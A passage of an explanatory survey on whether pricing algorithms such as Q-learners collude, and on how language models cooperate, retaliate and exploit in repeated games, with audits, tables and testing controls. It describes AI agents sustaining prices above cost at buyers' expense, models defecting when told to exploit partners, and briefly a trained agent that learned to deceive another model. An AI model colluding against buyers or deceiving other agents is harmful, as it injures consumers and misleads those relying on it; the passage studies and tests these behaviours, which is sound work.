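One way to separate the two is to remove the agents' memory, since an agent cannot punish a price cut it does not remember. Calvano and colleagues did this in a market with identical products. As in their low-discount test from the section on frozen policies, agents that explored at random priced competitively, while agents that relied on optimistic estimates kept prices well above cost. The second group's collusion was therefore spurious.

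Lowering the discount factor, δ, also reduced collusion in the 2020 market, where the profit measure fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent as δ fell to 0.35. Even without collusion, the measure could be about 12 per cent because the exact equilibrium price was not among the 15 available. Profits rose slightly at still lower values of δ, and Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of δ on how fast the agents learn.

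These checks make it likely that the high prices in the main experiment had something to do with memory or future profits. They do not show that the learned responses make undercutting unprofitable. The evidence for that comes from the forced price cuts, which have drawn most of the criticism.

### Objections to the price-war evidence

A punishment for undercutting should presumably follow price cuts, not price rises. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin found that both trigger the same price wars in this market. When Epivent and Lambin shifted the available prices below the competitive level, the agents even punished rises towards that level. Grim trigger also punishes price rises, so the collusion can still be genuine, but Calvano and colleagues find it puzzling that agents would learn to do this by trial and error.

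Calvano and colleagues had offered another argument in 2020 that the agents had learned to punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices further before returning to their earlier prices. They argued that a system drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot like this. But that argument is weaker for agents that store a separate response for each pair of past prices. Nearby prices can lead to completely different responses, so such agents may take an indirect path back without having learned to punish.

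They also found a correlation of 0.76 between harsher punishments and higher profits across training settings. Part of this may be arithmetic, because after a forced cut, rivals dropped their prices to between about 1.5 and 1.6 from most starting points, so those that had been charging more made larger cuts.

den Boer and colleagues showed that the full pattern can arise without an equilibrium. Their example is the pair from the section on frozen policies in which only one player deters defection. With the payoffs of the two-price market, a forced cut by the deterred seller produces the full pattern at any δ above 0.27.

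They also trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in the two-price market. In 41 per cent of pairs both sellers learned win-stay lose-shift, and in 2.4 per cent both learned grim trigger. Another 3.6 per cent always charged the competitive price, and about 53 per cent learned rules that were not an equilibrium. Both sellers nevertheless charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria.

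The agents needed exploration to fade slowly in order to learn those equilibria. Win-stay lose-shift became an equilibrium only after the exploration rate fell below 29 per cent, and the agents then needed further random moves to find it. When den Boer and colleagues made exploration fade ten times as fast, the share of pairs that learned either collusive equilibrium fell from 46 to 16 per cent. At a hundred times the original speed, it was 1 per cent.

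### New partners and limited information

A firm would normally train its pricing software before using it, so the software would then compete against rivals it had not trained with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this in a version of the market with 20 prices. They trained pairs of agents that differed only in their random seeds, then switched off learning and swapped partners between pairs. During training, the agents had earned between 70 and 87 per cent of the extra profit available from collusion. With new partners, they earned competitive profits on average.

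The agents had learned different ways of returning to high prices. Two pairs could settle on the same price but respond to the same forced cut with quite different price wars. When an agent from one pair played against an agent from the other, play could end in several patterns, none of which was the high price both had learned. If the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the extra profit fell by 72 per cent on average.

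Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each agent see only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, these agents still learned to charge high prices, and their profits were almost the same with new partners as with old ones. Letting them keep learning made the results worse.

This robustness is less impressive than it sounds, because a frozen agent that sees only its own last price follows a fixed sequence of prices whatever its rival does. Changing its partner therefore cannot change what it charges, and a rival could undercut it indefinitely without provoking a response. Such an agent does well in cross-play but should fail a best-response test.

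*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) found that agents with the same restriction can still produce what looks like punishment. These agents had five prices to choose from and sold closer substitutes than in the original market. Courthoud forced one agent to undercut its rival for one round. The rival could not see the cut and kept its price high, but the undercutting agent lowered its price further before returning to the high price. It gained profit in the first round, then lost profit through its own response.

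This self-punishment can stop an agent from learning to undercut:

1. Late in training, the agent rarely explores, so it almost never tries two unusual prices in a row.
2. When it undercuts once, its learned rule then makes it charge an even lower price.
3. It counts the resulting loss as part of the cost of undercutting, although its rival did nothing.
4. It therefore goes back to the high price without discovering that it could have kept undercutting at a profit.

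The economist Joseph Harrington had suggested that, in a market as simple as this one, authorities could ban algorithms that respond to a rival's past prices. Courthoud's agents comply with that ban and still charge high prices.

Courthoud proposes testing for collusion by retraining one agent while its rival stays frozen. Retrained agents earned more than before against both the restricted rivals and rivals that saw both prices, but gained nothing against a rival that always charged the competitive price. However, the test detects collusion only if the retrained agent can exploit it. Against a win-stay lose-shift seller with a high enough discount factor, the retrained agent would find nothing better than colluding, so the test would classify the most durable kind of collusion as competition.

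Since an authority can hardly order firms to retrain their software in a live market, Courthoud also tried retraining agents on recorded prices and profits. The retrained agents chose more competitive prices, but those that saw both prices did not earn significantly higher profits.

### The October 2026 audit

The studies above mostly applied one test each, to different sets of agents. In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a series of tests on the same 1,024 pairs of frozen Q-learners in the original market with 15 prices. They trained each pair for 2 million rounds.

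| Result | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lowers its price after a one-round undercut | 1,013 | 99% |
| Both agents return to their earlier prices or price cycle | 1,006 | 98% |
| All 225 starting states lead to the same lasting pattern | 914 | 89% |
| Rival lowers its price after a one-round price rise | 960 | 94% |
| A one-round undercut is unprofitable | 946 | 92% |
| Neither agent could gain by any deviation | 1 | 0.1% |

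The first two rows reproduce the original price war. The third shows why prices return after any disturbance. If every state leads to the same pattern, prices return after a cut, a rise or a random error, whether or not the response deters price cuts. Punishment may still work, though, because two win-stay lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every state.

The last two rows contain the strongest evidence against deterrence. The best response to each frozen partner raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 per cent, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response. A one-round undercut earned 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 later, for an average net loss of 0.173, but the agents in that test went back to their learned rule after undercutting, whereas a best response could include further deviations.

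The agents therefore punished single price cuts effectively but did not deter a rival that could plan ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that collusion lasted because the agents had stopped exploring and never tried the profitable plan, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also measured how far prices rose above the competitive level, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit. Agents averaged 0.669 with their training partners and 0.134 in 2,000 pairings with agents from other runs, a fall of 80 per cent. Even pairings between agents that had learned the same price averaged only 0.138, because the agents lacked a compatible way of returning to that price.

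**Scripted rivals.** Trained agents also played against a grim-trigger seller that started at a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of them undercut it, which ended cooperation permanently. This shows that most agents had not learned to cooperate with punishing sellers in general. The undercutting may partly reflect a clash of conventions, since an agent can treat an unfamiliar high price as a departure from what it learned. The price index averaged 0.155 across nine scripted rivals, and was only 0.22 even against a rival that always charged the joint-profit price.

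**Reaction to the rival's price.** At the prices where each pair had settled, the agents' responses to different rival prices had an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with the best responses for a single round. This is weaker evidence against punishment than the other tests provide, because a seller that gives up profit now to deter future price cuts would also depart from the best one-round response.

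Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a table with 225 states can hold a punishment rule by writing two such rules by hand. Under the first, a seller charges the competitive price whenever its rival's last price was too low. Under the second, it also keeps charging the competitive price once it has started, using its own last price as a record that punishment has begun. When a scripted rival undercut for five rounds, the first seller punished it for five rounds and then cooperated again, while the second never cooperated again. The trained agents had tables of the same size but did not learn rules like these.

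### Evidence for working punishments

Calvano and colleagues had checked for equilibrium themselves in 2020. In about half of their training runs, both agents appeared to play best responses in the states that normally occurred. The average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2 per cent in those states and less than 2 per cent over all states. They rarely found a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

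These figures seem hard to reconcile with an audit in which only one pair in 1,024 was free of profitable deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check considered a single deviation, after which the agent returns to its own rule. The description of the method fits this reading, because it involves solving linear equations, which give the value of following a fixed rule. Finding the best plan requires choosing the best action in every state. Checking single deviations only on the path can miss a profitable plan, as it did for the tit-for-tat players in Ali's exercise.

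Training also accounts for part of the difference. The audited agents trained for a fixed number of rounds, restarting every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 per cent, and the one-round undercut was unprofitable in all five. That gain is still large, but five pairs are too few to estimate precisely how much the original agents could have gained.

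Collusion can also recover after a change of partners. Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained agents with learning left on and random exploration switched off. The profit measure fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then rose to somewhat below 85 per cent in less than a tenth of the original training time.

That recovery still took many rounds. If prices change once an hour, 10,000 rounds take more than a year. The original training is even less practical in a live market. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at δ = 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of a seller's discounted total. A firm can avoid this slow learning in the market by training its agent in advance, but the agent then has to coordinate with one it did not train with.

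Newer algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick used soft actor-critic agents, whose neural networks can choose any price within a range and generalise from one price to nearby ones. These agents trained for 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for the original Q-learners. After training, a one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the cases Frick tested. Where it was profitable, it usually raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent.

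Frick describes the successful cases as mutual best responses, but a one-round undercut is too weak a test to establish that. In the audit, 92 per cent of pairs passed a similar test, but almost all of those pairs contained an agent that could profit from a better plan. The share of unprofitable undercuts is also hard to interpret on its own. It was higher, at 41 per cent, after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and an agent could gain little by undercutting.

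Profits were also lower than in the earlier work. Frick's agents averaged about 30 per cent on the profit scale, while choosing prices at random would have given about 40 per cent. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, another neural-network method, exceeded 80 per cent in around 5,000 rounds, but they charged high prices without punishing undercutting. Agents can therefore harm buyers quickly without reciprocity.

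The clearest example of a real punishment comes from a smaller market. The Q-learner in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 in a market where buyers paid at most 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. It learned a form of win-stay lose-shift, charging 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and 1 otherwise.

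If both sellers charge 4, each earns 120. A seller that undercuts at 3 earns 180, and both then earn 30 for a round before returning to 4. Undercutting does not pay if

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

The continuation probability was 0.95, so the punishment was strong enough. Normann and colleagues report that an identical copy could not profitably exploit this algorithm.

The researchers then gave 200 people the option of using the algorithm in five repeated games, while another 100 set prices without it. Some of the 200 could override the algorithm's prices, and the others, if they chose to use it, had to leave it in control for a whole game. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to it than in the group without. People had often overridden the algorithm's prices or undercut them.

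The rule may have made recovery harder. If a person undercuts the algorithm once and returns to 4 in the next round, the algorithm charges 1 in that round. Because the two prices differ, it charges 1 again in the round after. To restore the high price, the person has to charge 1 in the same round as the algorithm. Two copies of the algorithm do this automatically, but a person who has not worked out the rule may not.

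### Limits of the evidence

The audit supports firm conclusions about only one kind of agent in one market. All its Q-learners stored their values in tables, faced the same demand function and had a discount factor of 0.95. Tests that use forced deviations, scripted rivals or unfamiliar partners also work for neural networks that can choose any price, but tests that require listing all 225 states don't.

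Tables also make it hard to learn what to do in rare situations, because agents can't apply what they learn about one pair of prices to another. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained agents for 2 million rounds, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit measure of 70 per cent with 100 prices, but they trained their agents until the agents' preferred prices stopped changing. The two measures also differ, since one tracks prices and the other profits. The effect of a finer price grid therefore depends partly on how long the agents train.

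Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which average margins rose by almost a third after nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station adopted them. This suggests that interaction between the algorithms raised prices, but we cannot tell from market data how each algorithm would have responded to a price cut that never happened. Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated version of the market, which they cannot do with human managers.

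## Cooperation among language models

Testers could read a pricing agent's rule from its table of 225 states. A language model has no such table, and its choice can depend on any word in the prompt. But a tester can still check how the model responds in any state by describing a past round to it and asking for its next move.

### Asking for the rule

Pal and colleagues used this approach to infer a memory-one strategy for each of five models. In the prompt, they described an interaction over several rounds with two options, L and R, and gave the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). They did not name the game or mention cooperation. They then told the model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for a single letter without an explanation. Each model answered 50 times for the opening round and 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes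 of the previous round.

The table gives the closest known rule for each model. The Forgiver rule defects only after the partner has exploited it. The last column, derived from the inferred probabilities, shows what happens when two copies of a model have been cooperating and one defects by mistake.

| Model | Closest rule | Details, out of 50 answers | Rounds until both cooperate again |
|---|---|---|---|
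| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | Exact match | Never, without another mistake |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperated 41 times in the opening round and 21 times after mutual defection | 9.5 on average |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | Exact match | Never, unless both make a mistake at once |
| GPT-5 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver | Cooperated 27 times after exploiting its partner | About 3 on average |
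| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | Forgave exploitation 13 times and cooperated 28 times after mutual defection | 3.9 on average |

Forgiver recovers poorly from a defection when both players move at the same time. The offender cooperates in the same round that its partner retaliates, so the two keep taking turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do.

Only the rules of GPT-4o and Llama remain equilibria when each round has a 1 per cent chance of being the last. The other three do not, but the gain from deviating can be tiny. Against Forgiver, a permanent defector alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, the same as from steady cooperation. If the game may end, the 5 counts for more because it comes first, so the defector averages 3.01 at a 1 per cent stopping chance and 3.67 at 50 per cent. The best-response gain measures this difference, which a yes-or-no test for equilibrium cannot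 show.

Fifty answers are also too few to rule out rare defections. If a model cooperates 50 times out of 50, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true cooperation rate still extends down to 93 per cent. If two copies each defected in 7 per cent of rounds after mutual cooperation, their cooperation would last only about seven rounds on average. Long games are better than short questionnaires for finding such defections.

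The inferred rule can also change with the amount of history in the prompt. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of only the last one, the rules for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama were no longer equilibria even in an endless game. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. This is another reason to test a model with the same amount of history it will have when it is used.

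### Changing the horizon, the payoffs and the instructions

A rule that suits one game may fail in another, so Pal and colleagues also varied the game. They first added a sentence to the prompt giving the probability, from 1 to 50 per cent, that the interaction would end after each round. As this probability rises, future cooperation is worth less and players should become less forgiving. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as it rose, though their rules were not equilibria. Claude Sonnet 4 used Forgiver throughout. Llama switched from its lenient rule to grim trigger when the prompt gave a stopping probability, whatever its value.

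They then varied the cost of cooperating in a game equivalent to a donation game with b = 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as the cost rose and came close to always defecting at very high costs. Claude Sonnet 4 kept to Forgiver at every cost below 10, even at 9, where a cooperative act adds only 1 to the pair's joint payoff. Most of the inferred rules were equilibria only up to a cost of 5, where c/(b − c) reaches 1 and one round of mutual defection stops being a sufficient punishment. GPT-4o did better at high costs because it switched from win-stay lose-shift to grim trigger.

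Adding one sentence of instruction had the largest effect. When told to "exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to defecting after every outcome, though GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the opening round. "Maximize your own number of points" also made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost always. Obedience may explain the first result, but it explains the second less well, because the original prompt had already said that the models' reward was their total number of points. Two agents that always defect earn 1 point each per round, instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. "Be a saint" made four models cooperate unconditionally, which leaves them open to exploitation.

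A different sentence about earning points can encourage reciprocity. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against programs that used extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. The three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, cooperated on average 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. The two ordinary models cooperated almost equally with both.

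In its written reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B often calculated the expected payoff of the current round alone and therefore defected. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total over the game. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones then grew from 53 to 80 points. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B. Developers who want reciprocity should therefore mention the total over all rounds and check that the model responds.

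### Retaliation, forgiveness and the end of the game

Forcing an agent to deviate during a running game shows how play continues afterward, whereas questions about imaginary rounds show only what a model would do next. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) forced such a deviation in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, using agents running on Gemini Pro. In each of ten rounds, two producers each chose a quantity, and the price fell as total output rose. Each earned 28.1 per round if both produced 3.75, and 25 if both produced 5, the equilibrium of the one-round game.

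After the pair had settled on the cooperative output of 3.75, the experimenters forced one producer to raise its output to 5.625, and the other retaliated by producing 5. When the experimenters then cut the first producer's output to 2.5, the other forgave it and returned to 3.75. Because 2.5 is far below the cooperative output, the test does not show whether the other producer would have done the same if the first had only returned to 3.75.

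The punishment was also weak. The offender gains 3.5 by defecting once against a cooperative partner. If it expects one round of retaliation and also produces 5 in that round, it loses only 3.1. Yao and colleagues also print a prompt for their other game that tells agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation. If the producers had similar instructions, their retaliation shows that they can follow such a rule, but not that they would choose it.

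Cooperation also weakened towards the end. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round nine and played its best response in round ten. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, four of five models cooperated even when they knew they were in the last round.

Jung and colleagues looked for a gradual collapse of cooperation in groups of five copies of the same model. Every pair played a ten-round match, and the agents then started new matches without knowing who their partners were. People in such games usually cooperate at first and then switch to defection, and with experience they switch earlier. The models often defected early or on and off instead. The round of first defection, a common measure for people, can therefore mislead, because an agent that defects once in round two and then cooperates gets the same score as one that defects in every round from then on.

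When two of the five agents had instructions to keep cooperating, the others cooperated more if they were reasoning models. Among ordinary models, the effect on cooperation across the group was negative. Agents that always cooperate can also encourage free-riding, as the earlier public goods experiment showed, so a designer cannot assume that adding them will help.

### Institutions and selection

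*CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) compared repetition with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile, using the same six models in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

Under the reputation mechanism, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's past actions. The other two mechanisms, mediators and contracts, apply to a single round. A mediator is a program that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. In the donation game, a suitable plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. If a player who defects must pay its partner 2, cooperating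 earns 1 more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
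| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. More information about earlier partners lowered payoffs further. Contracts did best in the mixed group partly because one good proposal was often enough, and the models then found it easy to choose an action. But unlike repetition, contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and mediators need everyone to trust a program.

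The last column comes from a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earn more than average become more common. All models start with equal shares. In this equal mix, even a model that reciprocates well often meets partners that defect or play badly. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned the least under repetition, at 0.50 and 0.54. As low earners like these become rarer, the other models meet more partners they can cooperate with, and the average rises to 0.99.

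Without any mechanism, selection lowered the average to 0.02. It removed GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the one-round games and earned −0.13, less than it would have if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues therefore read the rise under repetition as a sign of robustness, since cooperation would increase if users kept switching to whichever model earned the most.

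That conclusion covers only competition among the six original models, because the simulation cannot introduce a new strategy. A fully cooperative population can still be vulnerable to a new defector if too many of its members cooperate unconditionally, and a score of 0.99 does not rule this out.

A newly trained exploiter, like the agent described in the section on training that learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, would be a harder test. Tewolde and colleagues leave fine-tuned agents and agents with extra code around the model to future work. Their games also begin with no history, so the scores do not show what the agents would do if they started from CD or DD, or whether they could recover from a forced defection.

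### Strategies that models write as programs

A tester can also obtain a model's rule by having the model write its whole strategy as a program, which the tester can then run from any state. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, did this with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeating a study that Willis and colleagues had run on older models. For each of three prompt styles, every model wrote 25 cooperative, 25 neutral and 25 aggressive strategies in words and then turned them into code.

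The programs played 1,000-round games with Axelrod's payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents in which agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, until only one of the three attitudes remained. When the attitudes started in equal numbers and the agents made no mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. The neutral attitude had a narrow lead in the other two.

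When 10 per cent of moves went wrong, aggressive strategies took over more often in all 12 combinations. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies were the most successful before mistakes were introduced, winning 70 per cent of simulations under one prompt style, but they won only 42 per cent with mistakes. The test is severe because, at this rate, even two players who always intend to cooperate have a mistake about every five rounds.

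These results concern how well each model's strategies compete. The results do not show which attitude a model would adopt by itself, because the prompts asked for each attitude. Each condition also used only one set of 75 strategies, so a new set might give different results.

### Recognising a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma appears throughout the text that language models learn from, so a model may recognize the game and reproduce a well-known answer without working out what the given payoffs require. This is an unusual state-specific shortcut, because the state includes the story and the numbers as well as past moves.

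One of Zúñiga Bolívar's three prompt styles disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. The table shows the share of simulations without mistakes in which aggressive strategies took over, for this style and for the direct description of the game.

| Model | Equal start, direct | Equal start, disguised | Aggressive majority, direct | Aggressive majority, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
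| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |

Aggressive strategies did better for every model when the game was disguised, possibly because the direct description led models to reproduce well-known reciprocal rules, which resist exploitation. But the models also had to translate strategies from the disguised game back into the original one, and this may have weakened the strategies.

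Bin Tareaf tested for memorised answers more directly by changing the payoffs so that cooperating was best in every round, whatever the partner did. In this version, Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Last-round defection is a familiar result in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the model's payoff. Models' answers about whether they recognised the game did not predict how they behaved, so asking them was no substitute for this test.

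### Labels, formats and payoff scale

Irrelevant details of the prompt can affect cooperation even when a model does not recognise the game. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Pal and colleagues listed the cooperative option first in their prompt. A simple preference for the first option cannot explain their results, because most of the models always defected after their partner had exploited them. It could still have raised cooperation in other states.

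Such large effects were not typical. Across Bin Tareaf's environments, changing only the presentation shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told or how the simulation ran did so in 56 of 111. One change of the second kind, an instruction to reason step by step, reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. A tester who elicits a rule as a single letter without explanation may therefore learn little about an agent that reasons before it acts.

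*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varied how the prompt presented an agent's persona in ten-round games. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0 per cent with a more descriptive one. The largest difference between versions was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues treat the versions as equivalent, though a fuller description may emphasise some traits more.

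Against four simple programs, the same change of persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two of these programs always made the same move and a third chose at random, so none of the three could respond to GPT-5.2's moves. Two copies of a model can respond to each other's defections, which makes a small initial difference grow. The persona's effect was larger between copies than against the programs for three of the four models, but smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2. Testers should therefore try alternative prompts both between copies and against scripted partners.

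The scale of the payoffs affects how language models cooperate, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026). Scale should make no difference, because every threshold in the section on payoffs is a ratio of payoff differences, and multiplying all payoffs by 10 leaves it unchanged. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a way to separate the effect of scale from the effect of language. It multiplies every payoff in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by a constant, such as 0.1, and runs the same games in English and Vietnamese.

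### Controls for a language-model test

The table shows how a tester could apply these controls to the running example.

| Control | Change to the prompt | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels | Call the actions blue and yellow, and do not name the game | The rule changes |
| Reordered options | List defection first, then separately swap which colour means cooperation | The model favours a position or a colour |
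| Rescaled payoffs | Multiply 3, 2, 0 and −1 by 10 | The rule changes |
| Disguised story | Describe two workshops that can each spend 1 to send the other a part worth 3 | The rule changes |
| Another language | Translate the whole prompt | The rule changes |
| Reversed incentive | Pay a player 1 for cooperating instead of charging 1 | The model still defects, for example in the last round |

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses blue and yellow as neutral labels. Neutral labels may not be enough if the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, because a model could recognise the game from the numbers. Less familiar payoffs make this less likely. Disguising the game as a story needs more care, because the story can add real reasons to cooperate, such as friendship or the law.

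The tester should change one thing at a time and repeat all five questions for each version. A tester who compared only cooperation rates could miss a change of rule. If a disguise turned a grim-trigger player into a win-stay lose-shift player, two copies would still cooperate in every round as long as neither made a mistake, but they would return to cooperating after a defection. With 50 answers per question, the standard error of the difference between two versions can be as high as 10 percentage points, so detecting changes much smaller than 20 points takes more answers.

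The tester should then check each version's rule like any other frozen policy, using the four starting states, forced defections and the best-response gain. A good average across versions is not enough if the deployed prompt resembles the worst one. The tester should also record the exact model version, since a provider may change the model it offers under the same name. The models discussed here all date from before mid-2026, and developers using newer ones need to elicit those models' rules themselves. Even models in the same family can differ widely. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds and its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, in all of them.
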